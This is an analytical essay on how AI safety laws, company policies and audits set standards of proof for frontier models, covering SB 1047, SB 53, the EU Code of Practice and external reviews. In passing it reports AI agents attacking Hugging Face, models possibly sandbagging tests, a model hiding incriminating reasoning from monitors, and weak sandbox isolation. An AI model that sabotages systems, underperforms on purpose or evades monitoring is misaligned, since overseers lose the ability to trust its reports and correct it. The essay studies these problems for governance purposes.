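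Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but couldn't train the model until it knew. The Chamber said this "perpetual catch-22" would stop developers from training frontier models at all. That was an exaggeration, because a developer could train without the exemption if it followed the other rules. Still, it is hard to give an assurance about a model that doesn't exist yet. Under the June 5 draft, one way to do so was to predict that the new model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, but most developers train frontier models to be more capable than earlier ones.

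The committee also objected that, because the bill assumed models above a certain size were risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them from every duty. Wiener accepted the change, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. The bill kept the phrase "reasonable assurance" but now required the developer's safety protocol to give that assurance that no model would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

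The committee also noticed that the bill required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It looked the word up in Merriam-Webster, worried that developers would only have to try their best not to release such a model, and replaced the word with a prohibition.

The same committee analysis reprints part of the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. According to the letter, confidence in an AI system's safety "must be well justified and increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". The analysis put this graded standard of proof before legislators, but no draft of SB 1047 made it a rule.

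### From assurance to care

In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. According to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the sponsors' reasons were that models can behave in unexpected ways, so developers can't foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is already the most common standard in American injury law. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

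Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes the change partly to false claims about the earlier drafts. Opponents had said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, although the bill by then said explicitly that certainty wasn't necessary. Brookings expected the new wording to lead to less rigorous safety but more legal certainty, because courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care.

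The two phrases also set different tests, because assurance depends on what the developer knows and care depends on how it behaves. A company could hire excellent testers, run every test they recommended and still be only 70 percent sure that its model was harmless. It would have taken reasonable care but could not give much assurance. Judging the company by its care seems fair when the possible harm is minor. When the possible harm is a mass-casualty attack, the public needs to know whether the model is safe, which the company's diligence only partly establishes.

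Besides requiring care, the final bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), bars a developer from releasing a model if there is an "unreasonable risk" that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. What counts as unreasonable probably depends partly on how severe the harm is. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. On that reasoning, a developer should run a $10 million test for a $1 billion harm if the test would cut the chance of the harm by more than one percentage point. For a $100 billion harm, a cut of more than a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough.

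So "reasonable" can call for stronger or weaker safeguards and more or less testing, but it doesn't change how sure the court must be. If the state had sued, it would have had to prove its case, and California's ordinary civil standard is a preponderance of the evidence. The state could have collected civil penalties for safety violations only after harm had occurred or when it was imminent. It could have obtained an injunction earlier, but according to Calvin only against a wrongful act that threatened irreparable injury. The developer would still have had to test the model and keep records, but the state would have lost if the evidence was unclear.

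Some of the final wording would have helped outsiders check the developer's work. The safety protocol had to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to see whether the developer had followed it, and the developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer also had to assess the risk that its own protocol would be insufficient, which is close to stating how confident it was in its safety claims. But that assessment was due up to 30 days after the model's first use, too late to inform the decision to release it.

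The bill also listed factors for a court to consider, including how the developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. If the whole industry were careless, this comparison would favor a careless developer. But the bill said the list was not conclusive, and American courts can find an industry's usual practice inadequate. In the 1930s, a court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though few tugs had them then.

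Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it covered the largest models regardless of how people used them and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

### What became law in California and New York

When California's legislators returned to the subject, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that it was risky both to act early on limited evidence and to wait for stronger evidence. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly avoids that choice by requiring developers to publish their own rules.

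SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. METR, a research group that tests AI models, quotes the central provision in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A company may therefore choose whether to grade its requirements by severity. The law doesn't specify how safe a model must be or how sure the company must be that it is safe, and it doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

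The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. If the framework says the company will consider pausing "as appropriate", it is hard to show that the company broke its word. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Publication lets competitors, journalists and customers see when a promise gets weaker, but they can do little more than complain.

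In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California and the European Union, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The governance framework applies to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise from getting around oversight. A regulator that enforced the governance framework might be unable to enforce the stricter practices outside it.

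The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended law dropped the ban and closely follows SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state now requires a frontier model to meet a standard of proof before release.

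### Acceptance criteria in the European Union

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes much closer to a standard. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes in part, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company decides what to do before it needs to act.

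The signatory then decides which risks are acceptable, explains why, and adds a safety margin, which must allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people might get around. The burden of proof is on the developer, because it may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has dealt with any unacceptable risk.

In an invented example, a company sets a tier at the point where a model doubles a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. In the company's trial, the model multiplies that chance by 1.7. Better prompting might increase this effect, so the company adds a margin. A margin of 30 percent raises the figure to 2.2, which puts the model in the tier, while a margin of 10 percent raises it only to 1.9, which doesn't. Outsiders can check this arithmetic, but the company chose both the tier and the margin.

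The Code's recitals also call for scrutiny, particularly the detail of documentation, to be proportionate to the risk. This makes the Code one of the few official texts that clearly require more evidence, as well as more safeguards, for a more serious danger. But the AI Act defines risk as a combination of severity and probability, so the Code has the same circularity as severity classes based on expected harm.

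The EU's AI Office can question a company's justification, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act. If officials reject enough weak justifications and publish their reasons, those decisions could gradually establish what "acceptable" means, instead of leaving companies to define it themselves.

### "Commensurate" and "proportionate"

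International texts are vaguer. Under the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed on in 2023, organisations that develop advanced AI should monitor their systems after release "as and when appropriate commensurate to the level of risk". Monitoring should increase with the danger, but the code doesn't require developers to prove anything and sets no penalty for monitoring too little.

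At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The promise is strict about safeguards, but it sets no minimum for how confident a company must be that the risk is below the threshold, so a company that was 51 percent sure could claim to have kept it.

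Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors asked for more in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* that same month. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proving that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They also wanted governance to match the magnitude of the risk, with "commensurate" measures for exceptionally capable systems, including licences and the power to halt development. The article ties the strength of these measures to severity, but it doesn't state how the proof required of developers should scale.

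Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, did connect them in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and asks for more proof as these strengths combine:

- **Strong in none of them.** The developer needs no approval.
- **Strong in one.** Depending on the use, the developer may need a safety case before deployment.
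- **Strong in two.** The developer needs a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, together with independent audits.
- **Strong in all three.** The safety case has to guarantee that limit and show that people can control the system and switch it off. A national authority must also approve a safety plan before training starts.

Systems above a limit on computing power would be illegal until countries agreed to raise it.

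The evidence required gets stronger from one tier to the next, so this is a graded standard of proof, but the tiers are based on capability, which is only a rough guide to severity. A system strong only in intelligence could be extremely dangerous if it specialised in designing viruses, yet it might need less proof than a fairly harmless office assistant strong in two of the three capabilities. Aguirre leaves the authorised levels of risk to governments, which would have to set figures before anyone could apply his scheme.

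### What company policies require

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR. Nine set out conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Most named dangerous capabilities and promised to strengthen safeguards when a model acquired them, so more severe risks mainly led to stronger safeguards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the same companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because its policy relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. A company could have scored 54 percent by copying the best practice on each criterion from its competitors.

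Some of the capability thresholds are clearer. OpenAI's "High" level for biology begins when a model gives beginners meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Fixed comparisons are useful because a company that compared each model with its latest rivals could always report that the model added very little, even if the models together had made an attack much easier.

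The thresholds specify when a company must act, but rarely when it has done enough. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further for models that could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. It required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most relevant risks from misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to "acceptable levels" (quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025). A more capable model therefore needed a different kind of evidence as well as more safeguards, although Anthropic decided what was acceptable.

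Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports and public safety plans. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The change reflects the argument that a single company's restraint may only postpone the harm, and it makes the required level of safety depend on how fast competitors are moving. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic later delayed training new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any safety incident. A company can be more careful than its policy requires, but outsiders can't count on it.

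Google DeepMind built its 2025 framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. For weapons, a model reaches the first level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model near such a level triggers a response plan, which internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve. The framework doesn't specify how sure these reviewers have to be.

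### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

On September 29, 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes recommendations on training, containment and monitoring. One is for developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which this would block further progress. Company policies rarely include rules like this about the quality of the evidence.

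The same guidelines called safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, and the guidelines did not cover internal use or public release. The guidelines therefore set out a goal, and did not yet make training runs conditional on a successful safety case.

By November 18, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, when they know least about a model's behaviour, they rely mainly on isolating and monitoring it. Tying the requirements to capabilities and access is sensible, but OpenAI has published no definition of "sufficient". Its safety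 advisers and board committee "may" review the decision, so they apparently don't have to.

In September OpenAI also proposed international standards that would cover its competitors and include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such definitions would fill one of the biggest gaps in all these texts. Each government would decide whether a model that failed the standards could go on sale, because the proposal was explicitly not a system of licences or compulsory approval before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

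On November 30, OpenAI went further with its proposal that developers show sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested deciding when a model reaches a threshold by using other tests alongside perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

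A perplexity value is precise but may not be very useful. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The developer would therefore control the measurement that determines when it has to prove anything. The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits.

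### Which texts a stranger could apply

Could an official who has never worked at an AI company use one of these laws, codes or policies, and a developer's complete file, to decide whether the developer may proceed?

| Text | What rises with severity | Who has to show what | Named standard | If the standard isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | Mainly safeguards | Developer, to escape most duties | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | More safeguards, and no training if an unreasonable risk remains |
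| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Safeguards and testing, through the word "reasonable" | State must prove a violation | Reasonable care and no "unreasonable risk" | Release is illegal, but most penalties follow harm |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Whatever the developer chooses | State must prove a violation | Developer's own framework | A fine |
| EU Code of Practice | Safeguards and evidence | Developer must justify the risk | "Acceptable", with a safety margin | Developer may not proceed |
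| Hiroshima code | Monitoring | Nobody | "Commensurate to the level of risk" | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments | Safeguards | Company, by its own assessment | Company's own thresholds | Company promises to stop |
| Aguirre's tiers (proposal) | Safeguards and evidence | Developer | Risk below an authorised level | No approval |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Safeguards, and evidence in one case | Company's own staff | "Acceptable levels" | Pause, a pledge weakened in 2026 |
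| Google DeepMind, 2025 policy | Safeguards and internal review | Company's own staff | Approval by internal bodies | Company decides |
| OpenAI, November 2026 practice | Safeguards, and evidence at each stage | Company's own staff | "Sufficient" protections | Model doesn't advance |

An inspector couldn't check whether a company had met most of these requirements. Under SB 53, she could check whether the company had kept its promises, but there would be little to check if it had promised only to use its judgement. The company policies don't define "sufficient", so she would have to find the people who know what it means.

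The final text of SB 1047 uses the standard of "reasonable care." Judges and juries with no training in surgery or engineering already apply this standard to surgeons and bridge builders, by listening to experts and comparing what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done. This method works best after an accident, when people know what went wrong. It would help much less before a model is released, because no court has yet decided how careful a frontier developer has to be.

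The EU Code gives her more information than any other text now in use. She would have the company's tiers, its margin and its reasons. She could ask why the margin was 10 percent rather than 30, but she would have no figure of her own to compare it with.

Figures make a policy easier to apply, but not necessarily better. METR notes that xAI relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Under its August 2025 policy, the company would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, which included requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. But a criminal whose first request failed could send another. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts would give him a better than even chance of an answer.

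## How safety evidence is audited, and what outside reviewers have found

xAI's limit of one in 20 is only as good as the measurement behind it, and developers mostly measure their own models. Many don't promise even an internal check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve company policies scored zero for the part that internal auditors play.

### What an auditor has to check

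Suppose a developer's file on a new coding model contains five statements. The worst credible harm is serious but not catastrophic. The chance of that harm is below one in 10,000 a year. The model did nothing dangerous in 3,000 trials. The company is 95 percent sure of its estimate. The board has approved the release.

When the standard of proof rises with the severity of harm, an auditor has to check five things: the severity class, the risk estimate, the trials behind it, the stated confidence, and the release decision. She might find that the model can reach the update system of a widely used program, which would put the harm in the catastrophic class and raise the standard for everything else. The estimate might cover the public chat service but not the version with more tools that the company's own engineers use. She would repeat some of the trials and look for failed ones that the company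 left out. The 95 percent confidence might be one manager's guess, and she might learn from the minutes that the board approved the release before the results came in.

An auditor should check whether the board understood what it was approving. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes a written justification of why each simplification in a safety argument is "true enough" for the decision. The assumption that nobody will attack the system might be true enough for a trial with 20 employees, but not for a public release.

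An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion about a company even when her findings about the parts she examined are correct. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call this an abstraction error in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). For example, she might correctly find that a company's main product is well protected but miss that thieves could copy the model from a poorly guarded research server and run it without those protections. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

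### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. When they audit a company's yearly accounts, they give reasonable assurance. They confirm balances with the bank, count some of the stock, and test the company's controls, then state that the accounts are fair in all material respects. A review, which is often used for quarterly results, gives limited assurance. The accountants mostly question managers and look for unusual figures, then report that they found nothing to suggest a material error.

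Neither level of assurance has an official percentage. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the value of a report that accountants found no problems depends on how thoroughly they looked.

An error is material if it could change a reader's decision. In an AI audit, whether an error is material depends on how close the developer's confidence level is to the required threshold. An error that lowers confidence from 99.5 to 99.2 percent changes the decision if the threshold is 99.3 percent, but not if it is 99 percent.

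### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each level, auditors also receive the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
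| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs; safety cases; incident records; staff from several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; any decision or process | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
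| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; facilities at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The auditors' methods also change with the level. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but otherwise rely largely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they review major decisions as the company makes them and compare its use of computing power with the training runs it has declared. At AAL-4, several independent teams check the company and may take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

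The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Accountants would call this limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues concede that such a short engagement wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries.

As with the Common Criteria, a higher level doesn't mean a safer product. Auditors could establish at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

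### Whether a worse harm needs a higher level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't assign levels to particular harms, but suggest higher ones where people are more concerned about a risk or the company has strong incentives to cut corners.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the level could follow from the bar. Suppose a board is 95 percent sure of a safety claim before the audit, and the auditors never reject a true claim. The smaller the share of false claims the auditors would miss, the more a clean audit should raise the board's confidence.

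| False claims the auditors would miss | Confidence after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| All of them | 95% |
| One in 2 | 97.4% |
| One in 5 | 99.0% |
| One in 50 | 99.9% |

If the bar for a severity class is 99 percent, the board needs auditors who miss no more than about one false claim in five. If it is 99.9 percent, they can miss only about one in 50. Because the bar rises with severity, the level of audit should too. It should also rise with the company's motive to hide a problem, even if the harm is the same, since a false claim is then more likely and harder to catch.

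These miss rates are not estimates for the four AALs. A regulator could estimate the actual rates by planting known faults in a practice file and counting how many the auditors miss.

Cost is a weak reason to choose a lower audit level when the possible harms are severe. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Suppose moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 costs an extra $600,000 and cuts the share of false claims that auditors miss from one in two to one in five. If 5 percent of claims are false, the better audit catches an extra false claim in 1.5 percent of cases. It is worth the money if an undetected false claim would do more than $40 million of harm on average. A 4 percent chance of a $1 billion loss equals that amount.

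A bigger problem is that the higher levels may not be achievable yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. A rule that required AAL-4 for systems that could cause extinction-level harm would block all of them today, however good their safety cases.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

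*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Apart from that, the reviewers relied on published material, so they had less access than even AAL-1 assumes.

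DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, which means knowing enough about its own circumstances to exploit them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities, so DeepMind concluded that it lacked at least one of them.

The reviewers read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so they wouldn't influence one another. Then they worked out how the model could cause harm, checked each step of the argument, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe.

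DeepMind didn't define severe harm or set acceptance criteria. It gave no target for how far to reduce the risk and no rating of how critical the system was, so the reviewers couldn't determine how good the evidence had to be. DeepMind listed some weaknesses in its own case but didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

The wording of the claim also varied. In the abstract, the claim was that the models were "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. In the diagram of the argument, it was that the model "could not" cause severe harm, with no mention of scheming. An auditor could accept the abstract's version while still having a little doubt, but the diagram's version leaves no room for doubt and, taken literally, also covers harm from misuse.

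The reviewers had no acceptance criteria, so they could judge how strong the evidence was but not whether it was sufficient. They found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. Moderate support for the narrower claim might be enough if the potential harm were minor, but weak support for the claim about real use, which matters more, hardly seems enough when the harm could be severe.

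The reviewers also disputed the first step, DeepMind's claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm. They cited two accidents, the CrowdStrike outage and a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Knight's system sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. It is a strong example because if an honest mistake can get past the usual checks, deliberate sabotage might too.

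Another objection was that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Replying that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed to sandbag would be circular, because the tests were supposed to show whether it had those abilities.

The safety case was supposed to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but it specified no measurable change in a model that would end it sooner. The reviewers noted that developers are meanwhile working to improve abilities such as planning and understanding people, which make a model more useful but also better at deception.

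The review didn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and blamed most of the gaps on the immaturity of the field. Still, in four person-months, working mostly from public documents, they found basic omissions that DeepMind could have fixed before publication. Reviewers with this little access can find gaps in an argument but can't check whether the company ran its tests as described.

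### What the 2026 system cards offered

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, its most capable model, Anthropic reported that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research, and that outside testing by METR was "consistent with this conclusion". The testing is useful support for that claim, but it doesn't confirm the card's separate judgement that the risk from misaligned behaviour was low.

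Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties. Comparing models saves time, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. An auditor would want to know which earlier judgements that uncertainty affects, including any based on comparisons.

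Anthropic has sometimes given reviewers more information than the public. It removed some text from the public version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but said some external reviewers would see the missing parts. METR published a review of that report in March 2026.

OpenAI had to justify a riskier release, GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's capabilities. Shortly before the release, OpenAI said it planned to limit the most advanced cyber work to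 a group of testers at first.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. Even with no flags, a test of this size could only support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 18,000. The improvement over Sol also doesn't establish that Astra is safe enough, because Sol may have been far from meeting that standard.

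The same card gives a reason to doubt the comparison. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Suppose each model misbehaves 100 times. If monitors catch 90 cases from Sol but only 45 from Astra, the flags fall by half although the behaviour hasn't improved. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely, and OpenAI says its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. But an auditor should find out how much of the apparent improvement comes from weaker detection, for instance by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much the monitors catch.

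For some of its evidence, OpenAI worked with an outside company, Gray Swan, on tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.8 percent of such attacks, up from 96.2 percent for Sol. An outside partner makes such results more credible, but they don't cover what the model does on its own initiative.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Two weeks later it corrected some health scores because it had misconfigured the tests. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these changes, but anyone who had relied on the original card had to reassess their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those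 conditions are no longer met.

Later in September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, partly over the model's honesty. That is encouraging, because a company that never withholds a model may not be using its tests to make decisions. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, not an auditor, publicly explained the decision, and did so by comparing the new model with the old one, without saying how dishonest a model has to be before OpenAI refuses to release it.

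In 2026, developers also discovered that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not. Auditors should therefore test the isolation themselves rather than accept a company's description of it as evidence.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On September 12, Sam Altman pledged to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI with access like an employee's, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

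- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training and help OpenAI's researchers to debug them.

Depending on the task, outside assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models. Apollo will also see records of flagged behaviour and of OpenAI's interventions. Such records could help settle disputed facts. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

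But the access is narrower than an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and selects which staff Apollo can interview. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent company is suing OpenAI, but it quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would probably say nothing.

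OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. By the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, the programme resembles AAL-2 in its length and some of its technical access. Auditors at AAL-3 could interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety.

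### Audit laws and the White House accord

OpenAI says its programme also supports a promise it made to the US government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could probably keep such a promise with either a short AAL-1 review or years of scrutiny at AAL-3.

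State bills address other parts of the problem. Illinois's SB 315 deals with developers' duty to have audits, which prevents a company from skipping one when it expects bad results. California's AB 1405 deals with a register of auditors, which can help the public find out who they are. For either measure to support a standard of proof that rises with severity, the law would also have to tie the level of assurance to the severity class.

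### Independence, skill and access

An auditor who depends on a developer for income or future access has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose published terms of engagement and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

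Helping a developer creates a different conflict of interest. If Goodfire helps OpenAI improve a model's alignment and later reports on that alignment, it will partly be judging its own work. For the same reason, financial auditors face restrictions on auditing accounts they helped prepare. Goodfire's work may still make the model safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an independent audit.

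The field is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* had contributors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose. These contributors know the work better than almost anyone, but they would benefit if audits became compulsory, so other people should help write the standards.

Reviewers can't easily make up for a lack of expertise with effort. In the DeepMind review, the members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of the problems on first reading. Even experts can have too little time. According to Mother Jones, the two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan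 Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Scientific American's summary of Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their secrets, since a leaked model could do more harm than a missed audit finding. Auditors can work on company premises, or on company computers that record the auditors' activity. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets each side hide its material from the other during a test, but so far only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

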